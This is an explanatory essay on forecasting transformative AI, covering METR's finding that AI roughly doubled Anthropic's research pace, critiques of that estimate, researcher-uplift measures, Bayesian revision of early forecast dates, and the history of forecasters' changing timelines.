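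Unreleased models affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend.

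METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If that means 80% of the added speed, a company now moving at twice its old speed would move at only 1.2 times its old speed without AI, so AI would be multiplying its rate of progress by about 1.7. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

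Some of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began about when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them, although they saw early signs of it contributing on its own.

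### Other ways to read the steeper line

The benchmark result depends on how analysts draw the trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, so some of the apparent acceleration is catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them hides some of its real progress.

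Toby Ord offers a different explanation, which Rodriguez considers the strongest objection she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A reader, dprkay, refits the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and this fit matches the points well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair consists of different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the chart has fewer independent measurements than points.

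These refits reduce the estimated acceleration but don't eliminate it. They also use only the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the comparison between companies against public data. He expected to cast doubt on the result but says the check convinced him.

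A more basic objection is that something other than AI's help with research may have made the line steeper. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length by reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were still too weak. Anthropic's line shows no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from this training a year later. If so, each company sped up once, and the late-2025 change was not a second speedup of the industry's frontier.

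METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the fast pace has continued. A one-off improvement in method should bend the line once and leave it straight afterwards, whereas a strengthening loop should keep bending it upwards. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after the bend, although the data are sparse.

A straight line in the public scores fits both explanations, however. Research gets harder as a company uses up the easy improvements, and faster progress uses them up sooner, so keeping up a doubled pace for a year may require more and more help from AI. Most of the evidence that could distinguish the two explanations is redacted.

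### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely.

Outsiders can inspect the published AECI trend and argue about how to fit it, but they cannot check most of the case for the 80% figure or the analysis behind METR's tentative finding that no shortage of compute, data or ideas would stop progress within 12 months. The inability to check METR's analysis matters more for the early date, because how much AI will speed up AI research depends on those shortages.

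Even the full evidence might not have settled the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with the company's own analysis.

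### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling overall progress would require speeding up the people doing the research by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's study or see the unredacted version.

Her argument treats capability as the product of training compute and software. Better software lets a company get more from each unit of compute. The growth rates of the two add up, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software must supply all of the extra speed. Let *a* be the overall acceleration and *q* the old growth rate of compute divided by that of software. Software progress must then speed up by a factor of

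*a* + (*a* − 1)*q*

For a doubling, this gives 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as software, and 3 if it had been growing equally fast. Cotra also estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten times because the company has already used up several months of easier discoveries at the faster pace. The table applies the first two steps to METR's whole range, with *q* from 0.5 to 1 and on the assumption that AI causes all of the acceleration. It leaves out the final increase.

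| Overall acceleration | Needed speed-up in software progress | Needed speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Because of the squaring, a modest disagreement about the benchmark trend becomes a large one about how much AI needs to speed up researchers. AI needs to make them about three times as fast if Ord's 1.4 is right, but six to nine times as fast if METR's central estimate is right, even without accounting for discoveries getting harder.

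Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Such a speed-up would be impossible if more than a tenth of their former work still took as long as before, unless they had found other ways to get the same results. They may have done so to some extent. One researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. If they haven't, a tenfold speed-up is hard to reach, which is a reason to suspect that the true acceleration is below two, or that labour matters more than Cotra's equal split assumes.

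In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that. Cotra notes how well the newer figure matches her calculation, but METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company.

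METR (2026) had already made similar objections in a May review of an Anthropic risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. People may also count the time AI saves them on tasks that add little value and that they wouldn't have bothered to do without it.

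Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

In its October research, OpenAI encouraged more careful answers by asking researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would get as much done as the full team without agents, the agents multiply labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If labour and compute matter equally, the compute answer implies a multiplier of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

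Both figures are far below 12, but they come from a different company, and respondents may have disliked the thought of losing colleagues or imagined falling back on slightly older tools. The figures also describe the median researcher, and use varies widely. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Even so, the gap suggests that people give much higher numbers when asked a quick question about productivity than when asked what they would sacrifice.

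This difference greatly affects how early the date could be. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Project's uplift method puts an Automated Coder about five months away if the present uplift is 10, but about two years away if it is 1.7.

### What the companies say about their own thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy already had a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

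The private version of that report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

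METR's study largely supersedes these lower estimates, since it uses later models and finds that the company was already close to its threshold in August. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and the models it expects next. But the study measures well-specified tasks, so it does not address Naam's observation that agents inside OpenAI had become barely more reliable on ordinary work. It also does not show that AI has caught up with researchers in choosing which ideas to pursue.

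On 17 November, OpenAI reported a threshold of its own in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which classes its models' capabilities in several areas of risk, including AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the result: GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, but the company's other new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. For cybersecurity, OpenAI rates both models Critical, which is above High.

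This is evidence that Anthropic is not the only company whose models can contribute substantially to AI research. But the classification concerns what a model can do, whereas METR estimated how fast a whole company was progressing. A model could pass the threshold while experiments or human decisions still limited the pace of research. In its October figures, OpenAI described people as still central to its research.

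### From a doubled pace to an earlier date

If progress stays at twice its old pace, advances that would have taken six more years take three. If better AI also speeds up research further, the time shrinks more. The table starts from METR's central finding that Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in the past 12 months. It then varies how long each further step of that size takes.

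| Each further step takes | Time for three steps | Limit for any number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 10.5 months | 12 months |
| 70% as long | 18 months | 28 months |
| 90% as long | 29 months | 9 years |
| The same time | 36 months | None |
| 20% longer | 52 months | None |

The first row repeats what happened last year, when the pace doubled over one such step. Cotra uses this kind of extrapolation when she says that superintelligence could be less than a year away if acceleration compounds. She calls it naive, and one observed doubling is weak evidence that several more will follow. The lower rows are also possible, because new ideas get harder to find and Anthropic's human workforce grows no faster than before.

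METR lists reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and AI may soon automate more of the research. AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. In the other direction, METR may have underweighted causes other than AI, AECI's focus on checkable tasks, or the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

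Nobody knows how many steps separate present models from transformative AI, so the table cannot give a date. But a forecaster who thinks three steps would be enough, and gives the first two rows a combined chance of just over 10%, is giving transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within about 18 months.

The study should move some forecasts more than others. A forecaster who extrapolated from the slower trend of 2024 and early 2025 has to shorten the remaining time. But one who extrapolated from the time horizons of 2026 has already counted much of the acceleration, because those horizons come from models built with AI's help. Halving the remaining time in that forecast would count the same speed-up twice.

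## What evidence would move an early date, and how far?

A 10% date should change as time passes, when news makes a fast path look more or less likely, and when people deliberately slow development. Time alone usually moves it by months. One strong piece of evidence can halve or double the time remaining until that date.

### A year without arrival

If transformative AI has not arrived by date *s*, the forecaster removes the probability placed on earlier dates and scales up the rest. The chance of arrival by a later date *t* becomes

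P(*T* ≤ *t* | *T* > *s*) = (*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*))

where *T* is the date of arrival and *F* is the original cumulative distribution.

A lognormal forecast with a median of 4 years and a log standard deviation of 1 has a 10% date 1.1 years away and gives an 8.3% chance of arrival in the first year. If that year passes without arrival or other news, the new 10% date is where the original cumulative probability reaches 8.3% + 0.1 × 91.7%, or 17.5%, about 1.6 years from the start. This is almost half a year later than the original 10% date, but only about 0.6 years away by then.

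| Years without arrival | 10% date, from the start | Time left until it | Median, from the start | Time left until it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 | 1.6 years | 0.6 years | 4.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 4.5 years | 0.5 years | 7.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 8 | 8.7 years | 0.7 years | 12.8 years | 4.8 years |

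With this curve, a forecaster who learned nothing else would keep saying for years that the 10% date was about six months away. After the second year, the median date would also start to move later by more than a year for each year that passed.

One year without transformative AI is weak evidence against a forecast that gave that outcome a 92% chance. Four such years are stronger evidence if the forecaster has kept the same curve, because the chance of arrival by then was 50% on that curve. At some point, it is better to ask whether the curve was wrong.

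### Evidence for a fast or a slow world

Suppose a forecaster is unsure which of two worlds is real. The fast world has a probability of 25%, and in it transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving within two years. The slow world has a probability of 75%, and there the chance is 2%. The overall chance is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 2% = 9%

Then a test result comes in that is four times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the fast world by four, from 1:3 to 4:3, which raises its probability to 57%. The two-year chance becomes 0.57 × 30% + 0.43 × 2%, or 18%.

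The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker evidence. Its last column assumes that the yearly chance of arrival stays constant within each world.

| Likelihood of the evidence in the fast world, compared with the slow one | Probability of the fast world | Chance within two years | 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 8% | 4% | 5.6 years away |
| Half | 14% | 6% | 3.7 years |
| Equal | 25% | 9% | 2.3 years |
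| Twice | 40% | 13% | 1.5 years |
| Four times | 57% | 18% | 1.0 years |
| Ten times | 77% | 24% | 0.8 years |

Evidence about which world is real can raise the chance of arrival within two years to at most 30%, because that is the chance in the fast world. Raising it further requires evidence that the fast world is faster than the forecaster thought. Two years without arrival lower the probability of the fast world only from 25% to 19%, because arrival that soon was unlikely even in the fast world.

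Forecasters should often expect to make more revisions in one direction than in the other. Suppose the test result has a 40% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 10% chance in the slow one. The forecaster then has a 17.5% chance of seeing it and raising the probability from 9% to 18%, and an 82.5% chance of not seeing it and lowering the probability to 7%, which moves the forecast later. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 9%, because anyone who expected evidence to raise the probability on average should have raised it already.

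### Working backwards from a near date

A forecaster can test a near date before it arrives by asking what must happen first. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Anthropic had described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Greenblatt took this to require, at a minimum, AI that can do AI research and development with virtually no human help. He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously could not do this by the start of July 2027.

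Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt built a timeline for it. He assumed that progress would be fairly smooth and that powerful AI would finish training at the start of March 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a comparable system appears in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that October 2025 resembled the scenario's June 2025, so he compressed the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17, about 60% of their original length.

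| By | What the fast timeline required | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI succeeds at most day-long tasks | Speed-up roughly met; task success close or missed, depending on the measure |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; most two-week tasks | Speed-up disputed; task success missed |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; most tasks of many months | Speed-up disputed; task success missed |
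| October–November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easy-to-check software projects | Largely met, and months early |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Not met so far |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research and development | Still open |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Still open |

The tasks in the first three rows are a random sample of engineering work inside an AI company, timed for a competent engineer who is new to the project. Greenblatt proposed estimating AI's horizon on such work by halving METR's 50% time horizon. This gives six hours, just short of a working day, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about 20 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. The timeline had a horizon of months by September.

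The fast timeline required this horizon to grow from one working day in March 2026 to ten in June, doubling in less than a month. At the recent pace of about 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach ten working days around April 2027, ten months late. But OpenAI's figures for its own research imply a 50% horizon of only a little over two hours in October 2026, so by that measure AI has not yet reached even the March milestone.

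The speed-up of engineers is harder to judge. In April 2026, Greenblatt's best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was that research engineering at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.75, about what the timeline required for March. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the amount of code Anthropic merged that in the second quarter coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This is compatible with the June milestone but does not show that it was met. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

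The milestone for huge software projects had seemed one of the last steps before full automation, but AI had largely reached it by spring. Greenblatt cited his own experiments and a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. His earlier example of the milestone was a similar but harder project, rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language so that it ran as well as the original. Reaching the milestone early supports the fast timeline less than it would have seemed to in 2025, because AI turned out to be unusually good at work it can easily check.

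Full automation of research engineering by December now looks very unlikely. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's November study as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

These misses are strong evidence against a smooth path to powerful AI by March 2027, but only weak evidence against a sudden one. Greenblatt thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend in AI software engineering come about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the four months to the end of March is about 3%, and the breakthrough would have to take effect almost at once.

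### How far the milestones moved Greenblatt

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would respond to different outcomes. If June 2026 had matched the fast timeline, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to only about 15%. He would have put the probability by mid-2028 at 25% and his median at the start of 2031. Going from 6% to 15% corresponds to treating the match as a little under three times as likely if powerful AI arrives by early 2027 as if it doesn't.

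He would have moved no further because several hard steps remained. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Engineers are also only part of a research company, and he thought making them effectively ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Even after AI had completely automated engineering, powerful AI might be another one to four years away.

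He thought the most likely outcome for 2026 was a speed-up of 1.75 times and success at nearly day-long tasks by December. That outcome would have moved his dates slightly later, because it would have made above-trend progress less likely. Progress was faster than he forecast, at least by his own estimate of the speed-up, which reached 1.75 by April. He nearly doubled his 15% probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, which corresponds to seeing evidence a little more than twice as likely if that happens as if it doesn't.

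In the April post for Redwood Research, he listed observations on both sides. Two successive rounds of models had beaten his expectations, and he now expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. But AI's judgement was still weak, and he had watched models do "a lot of stupid stuff" while trying to automate research projects.

### Readings to watch

The inputs to a forecast also serve as thresholds for revising it. If Kokotajlo assumes that time horizons double every four months, a sustained doubling time of three months should move his date earlier, and one of six months should move it later. The thresholds below come mostly from inputs the AI Futures Project's forecasters chose in 2026, and the last row uses Greenblatt's milestone for March.

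| Indicator | Favours an earlier date | Favours a later date | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | Under 4 months | Over 4.5 months | About 3.6 months |
| Doubling time of coding uplift's excess over 1 | Under 5 months | Over 5 months | No agreed measurement |
| Leading company's revenue growth | More than sevenfold a year | Less than fivefold a year | About tenfold a year at Anthropic, as of April |
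| Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises more than 15 points a year | Rises fewer than 15 points a year | Nearly twice the earlier pace on Anthropic's own version |
| Success on AI companies' internal tasks | Above 50% on day-long tasks | Stuck below 50% | 35% on OpenAI's 4–8 hour tasks |

The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update shows how much such readings can matter. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the wait for any fixed number of doublings by 27%. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. A strong model can affect several inputs at once, so forecasters have to check that they are not counting the same surprise twice.

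The Project also compares events with its own scenario. In April it calculated that if events continued at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%. This method covers many predictions at once, but the result depends on which ones the forecasters include and how they average them.

Some impressive milestones are weak evidence for an early date. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure, whether or not the prediction came true, because Anthropic's staff were reporting a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed. He also expected AI companies to reach annualised revenue of about $100 billion by May 2027 without having built powerful AI,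 so reaching that figure would give him little reason to move his date.

Research taste, or judgement about which research to pursue, may matter most, but it is also where data is scarcest. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project moved towards an earlier date after P-Zero Research found, in preliminary results, that Claude Opus 5 was level with human experts in research taste. However, the test used tasks with checkable answers, where AI tends to do best.

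### Why uplift is both useful and hard to read

Uplift could move a forecast further than almost any other indicator. In Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey, respondents estimated the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times on average. Greenblatt thought the true overall figure was about 1.55. If he became convinced it was four, he wrote, his median for the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches a whole company's researchers would fall from five years to 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

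By four times he meant that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having every employee work four times as fast without it. Other definitions make the same number less impressive:

- **Parallel labour**: AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees. This is a smaller gain, because extra people cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence.
- **Current tasks**: the work done last week would have taken four times as long without AI. This counts low-value work that people took on only because AI made it easy.
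- **Share of the work**: AI does three-quarters of it. People may still spend as much time as before instructing and checking the AI.

Experiments can be biased too. In February, METR (2026) reported that more software developers were refusing to take part in a study that paid them $50 an hour and required them to do half their tasks without AI. Of those surveyed, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The study therefore missed some of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so its speedup estimates of about 1.04 to 1.2 are probably too low.

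Surveys probably err in the other direction. According to a May analysis by METR (2026), people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR still considers surveys useful because companies can run them quickly and cheaply. The change between two identical surveys may also be more informative than the level in either one, if the bias stayed the same. But a 10% date depends heavily on the level, and a range from 1.2 to 4 allows very different forecasts.

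### Why the same news can move two people apart or together

How far new evidence moves a forecast, and in which direction, depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose two people agree that AI's time horizon must grow from a work week to a work year, which takes about 5.6 doublings. One assumes each doubling takes three months, and the other assumes seven. Both then accept a new measurement of four months. The first person's expected wait grows from 17 months to 23, while the second person's shrinks from 40 months to 23.

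Greenblatt said in advance that if progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline he had built for Anthropic, he would move his dates earlier, and he thought Anthropic should move its dates later. That describes 2026 fairly well. He also said that a careful measurement of uplift well above his own estimate would shorten his timeline, and that one well below what some people at Anthropic believed should lengthen theirs, so a result of 2.5 could shorten his and lengthen theirs.

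People can also accept the same reading and disagree about what follows from it. Greenblatt models the pace of AI progress as

(2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

where *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up everyone's work. The exponent allows for a fixed supply of experiment compute, and the final third is progress from larger training runs. Doubling the pace takes a speed-up of about 5.3. By his reckoning, the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight. Anthropic wrote that it would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, which would be 40 if its survey figure meant the same thing. News of a fivefold speed-up would thus suggest to Greenblatt that progress had nearly doubled, whereas someone who accepted the figure of 40 would see a company far from that point. Greenblatt's own answer is uncertain too. With an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7, both of which he finds somewhat plausible,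 the required speed-up is 21 or 3.7.

Some forecasters have also accounted for news before it becomes public. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, many forecasters shortened their timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones. He notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The size of a revision therefore doesn't show how important a forecaster thought the study was, or whether they now expect an earlier date than someone who revised less.

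### What a pause changes

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown of frontier AI development. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. A slowdown would delay the arrival of transformative AI, but it would not change forecasts that assume no slowdown, such as those the AI Futures Project published in August.

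If all AI companies stopped for six months, starting now, and made no progress, the expected 10% date under the lognormal forecast with a median of four years would move from 1.1 years away to 1.6. When work resumed, it would still be 1.1 years of development away. The pause should not count as half a year of failed attempts, since nobody was attempting anything. The formula for non-arrival therefore has to use time spent on development rather than calendar time.

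Real pauses usually cost less time than they last. If one company stops training, its rivals may continue, its researchers can still work on ideas, and suppliers go on building chips. If progress continues at a fraction *r* of its normal pace during a pause of length *d*, the delay is

(1 − *r*) × *d*

A six-month pause in which progress continues at half pace delays arrival by three months. The delay may be shorter if the company later catches up using the chips and ideas it accumulated during the pause.

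Before anyone knows whether a pause will happen, an unconditional forecast has to average over both cases. If a pause has probability *p* and would cause a delay of δ, the chance of arrival by *t* is

(1 − *p*) × *F*(*t*) + *p* × *F*(*t* − δ)

A 30% chance of an immediate half-year delay moves the 10% date in the lognormal example from 1.1 years to about 1.25, a shift of less than two months. The shift is small because most of the probability of an early arrival comes from futures without the delay.

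The reason for a pause can also be evidence. A company might stop because its investors have lost patience, or because its newest model is more capable than the company can safely handle. In the two-world example, if a pause is twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one, learning of it brings the 10% date forward from 2.3 years of development to about 1.5. If the pause delays development by six months, the 10% date is about two calendar years away, which is still earlier than the 2.3 years estimated before the pause.

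## How have forecasters revised their dates since 2018?

Since 2018, forecasters have mostly moved their dates for transformative AI earlier, though not steadily. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 to 2027 within five years, then moved later, to the end of 2030. In November 2026 he concluded that an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027. Most of the dates on record are medians, because before 2026 these forecasters rarely published the date by which they saw a 10% chance.

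### Eight years of revisions

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project compiled records of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts from old posts, survey answers and memory. The table shows the main changes and adds Cotra's, from her 2020 report and 2022 update. A dash means the record gives no other probability or no reason.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Other probability | Stated reason |
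|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | Human–machine parity | About 2070 | 30% by 2040 | – |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020 | HLMI | About 2050 | 40% by 2040 | – |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | AI "point of no return" | 2030 | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – | None, but he had joined OpenAI |
| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – | Gaps between benchmarks and real work |
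| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – | A talk with Ryan Greenblatt about progress in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | 10% by 2027 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | 18% by 2036 | Biological anchors |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 | 15% by 2030 | A lower bar for the milestone, and continued progress |
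| Lifland, 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | Over 10% by 2036 | Distrust of a field that attracts people with short timelines |
| Lifland, July 2022 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 20% by 2036 | Surprisingly good scores on maths and general-knowledge tests |
| Lifland, January 2024 | AGI | 2038 | – | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Lifland, mid-2024 | AGI | 2035 | – | Partly, time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
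| Lifland, December 2024 | AGI | 2032 | – | Early model results and high RE-Bench scores |
| Lifland, April 2025 | AGI | 2031 | – | The two models behind *AI 2027* |
| Lifland, July 2025 | AGI | 2033 | – | Corrections to those models, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers |
| Lifland, November 2025 | TED-AI | 2035 | – | Early results from the AI Futures Model |

The Project's history has 24 dated entries for the two men. Only four include a probability other than 50%, and only Lifland's entry for 2021 includes one near 10%. A few others link to a full probability curve. For the rest, readers have to guess the early end of the forecast from the median.

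Some of the medians are guesses. In 2018, Kokotajlo put a 30% chance on parity by 2040 in a Metaculus forecast, from which the Project inferred that his median was "maybe" 2070. It inferred the 2050 figure for early 2020 in the same way.

Metaculus as a whole moved in the same direction. Its forecast wait for AGI has shrunk by 45 years. The site opened in 2015, so the passage of time can account for at most 11 of those years, and at least 34 come from forecasters moving their dates earlier.

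### How far did the early end move?

Where a forecaster gave two probabilities, the 10% date below is a rough estimate from a lognormal curve through both, except for Lifland's first date, which he published.

| Forecaster | Period | Median | 10% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to early 2020 | 2070 to 2050 | About 2024, unchanged |
| Cotra | 2020 to 2022 | 2050 to 2040 | About 2033 to 2029 |
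| Lifland | 2021 to July 2022 | 2060 to 2050 | About 2036 to 2032 |

Cotra's and Lifland's medians each moved ten years earlier, while their 10% dates moved about four years earlier. As a share of the time remaining, though, the 10% dates moved at least as far as the medians. The time until Cotra's 10% date fell by almost half, from about 12 years to between six and seven, while the time until her median fell by 40%.

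Kokotajlo's row is the least reliable because it is based on the Project's guesses. If his 2018 median was 2060, the same method puts his 10% date at about 2027. Either way, someone who saw only the headline figure of 2070 would not have suspected that he saw a sizeable chance of arrival in the 2020s.

### The slower year

Between February 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median to a date about two and a half years later. He attributed the first revision to the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, but suspected that it persuaded him because he had already seen pretraining progress slow down.

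In August, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo moved their dates later even though AI progress had sped up, because they had thought it might speed up more. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably good arguments for a very fast year, in which AI might already have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Instead, horizons had doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024, with no very large jump even though companies had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's revision and moved his median to the end of 2029. His earlier forecast had included a real chance of progress even faster than in an above-trend year.

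Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November, and the Project's new model prompted the last two years of that shift. By January 2026 his medians still differed from the model's by about a year and a half, later for the Automated Coder and earlier for TED-AI. He thought AI would improve faster after automating coding than the model projected, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

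### How newspapers turned this into a retreat

The Guardian reported on the new model under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that several of these articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one, either a median or the output of a model run at median inputs.

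The choice matters a great deal with a lopsided curve. These are three ways to describe the same change in Kokotajlo's views:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | Over 3 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, and a delay of two and a half years in nine months is substantial. But comparing a mode with a median overstates the delay by about a year and makes the old forecast look more certain than it was.

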